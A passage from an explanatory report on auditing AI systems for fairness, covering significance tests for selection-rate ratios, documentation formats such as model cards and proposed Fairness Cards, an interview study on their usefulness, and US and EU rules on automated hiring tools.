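where s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. A z of at least 1.96, ignoring its sign, counts as significant. In the hiring example, the rates of 50% and 30% give a ratio of 0.60 and a z of 2.9, so both conditions hold. With ten applicants in each group instead of 100, the ratio would be the same but z would be only 0.9.

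By this standard, 17.6% of the positions with enough data had adverse impact against Black applicants, or 10.6% after correcting for the number of tests. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to such positions. Only 40% of applicants had reported their race, so the true figures could differ. But the pooled ratio of 0.90 hid the problem, much as averaging over prompt families did in the Qwen audit.

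Small slices can also mislead by suggesting a disparity that is due to chance. *AgentFairBench* (2026) made 34 comparisons in hiring and other areas, and one fell below the 80% rule's threshold, with a ratio of 0.774. That comparison used 24 invented profiles, and the 80% rule alone doesn't account for sampling error.

It also helps to report each group's result and not just the gap between groups. Delaney and colleagues, who built OxonFair, recommend looking first at each group's performance, because it directly shows harms such as low accuracy.

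A baseline helps readers judge whether a gap is large. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points was larger than the 1.6 points that an earlier experiment found among human recruiters at 108 large American companies. Vohra and Ravikiran also planted artificial gaps to see what their test could detect. It recovered 0.48 of a planted gap of 0.50 ranking places but couldn't reliably detect a gap of 0.10. The same check would work just as well for a stereotype scorer.

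The other habit worth keeping is Fairlearn's practice of starting by asking who might be harmed and how. In the mortgage study, this led the researchers to examine the reasons given for denials as well as approval decisions. Borrowers have to address those reasons before they reapply, so a longer list means more work, and they can't tell what to fix from the code "Other".

### Model cards, datasheets and Fairness Cards

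Teams can record these choices in standard documents. A model card, a format Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019, describes a model's training, intended use and performance. A datasheet describes a dataset, including its purpose and contents. For a loan model, the two documents could cover most of what an auditor needs to know about a fairness result.

Vladimirova and colleagues argue that documentation methods from tabular machine learning leave out too much for generative models, including the prompts and the scorer. Company reports vary widely. Mixtral's gives results on two bias tests, while DeepSeek 3's has little or no explicit discussion of bias.

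The proposed Fairness Card has eight required fields, covering the system, its intended use, the harms and groups considered, the test procedure, the metrics, any mitigation and later monitoring. These are the main additions for generated content:

| Subject | What the card must disclose |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Prompt families, paraphrases and identity swaps |
| Decoding | Sampling settings, random seeds and number of outputs per prompt |
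| Refusals | Whether the results include them, and how often they occur for each group |
| Scorer | The classifier or human instructions, and the threshold for failure |

A company's card has to describe the whole product, including its filters and hidden instructions, but a research paper can use a shorter one. If the company can't release some of its test data, it has to say why.

An obvious objection is that cards encourage box-ticking, since a company could fill in all eight fields, cite the card as proof of fairness and change nothing. Vladimirova and colleagues reply that the card standardises disclosure and leaves the definition of fairness open, so that other people can see the choices and dispute them. This answers the worry that a card would impose one definition of fairness, but it is a weaker answer to box-ticking, because disclosure changes little unless somebody with the power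 to act reads the card. Vladimirova and colleagues accept that companies could choose flattering prompts and that the cards' value depends on independent scrutiny.

The people who might provide that scrutiny have doubts about existing documents. Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova interviewed 19 people from government, law and civil society in 2023 for *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* (2024). Each participant read a real model card, datasheet or similar document. They considered such documents valuable but described four barriers to using them for oversight.

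First, the documents served developers better than the people a system affects. One participant, looking at a card that focused on accuracy, said that "a more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better". Companies also tended to publish documents for their most presentable models, partly because admitting a known risk could make them liable. Participants thought transparency often changed nothing, and some felt that lists of limitations shifted responsibility onto users.

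The interviews recorded participants' beliefs and did not measure how often documents prevented harm. Most participants were American. The researchers worked for Microsoft, which publishes some of these documents, and some people refused to take part because of this affiliation. The sample may therefore have been more sympathetic to the industry than its critics generally are.

The study predates Fairness Cards, whose fields for intended use and harms could help with the first barrier. But a company could still choose not to publish a card for its most troubling product. Vladimirova and colleagues want cards to be mandatory for any generative system that is deployed or compared with others.

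### Selection rates in law

New York City requires tabular-style measurements. Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, bans automated tools for hiring or promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias and the results are public, as *BiasLab* (2026) explains. The results must include impact ratios, according to *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026). These are ratios of selection rates, like the 0.60 in the hiring example. The law would probably cover an LLM that selects the firm's applicants, but not the chatbot that drafts their letters.

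Federal support for such tests is weakening. The 80% (or four-fifths) rule comes from guidance that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) uses to identify possible discrimination. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines. The description fits the guidelines that contain the rule. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* and Appel (2026), in *FTC pares back disparate impact*, report that in August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission gave up discrimination cases that rely on unequal effects without evidence of intent.

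Companies can still face private lawsuits. Gao and colleagues describe a June 2026 federal ruling that Workday, which sells screening software to many large employers, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants.

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires mortgage lenders to report their decisions and standard denial codes, and Agarwal and colleagues got their data from these reports. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, which buy mortgages from lenders, now require lenders to document and oversee their AI systems.

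The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk and requires conformity assessments and continued monitoring, but it sets no equivalent of the four-fifths threshold. An amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).
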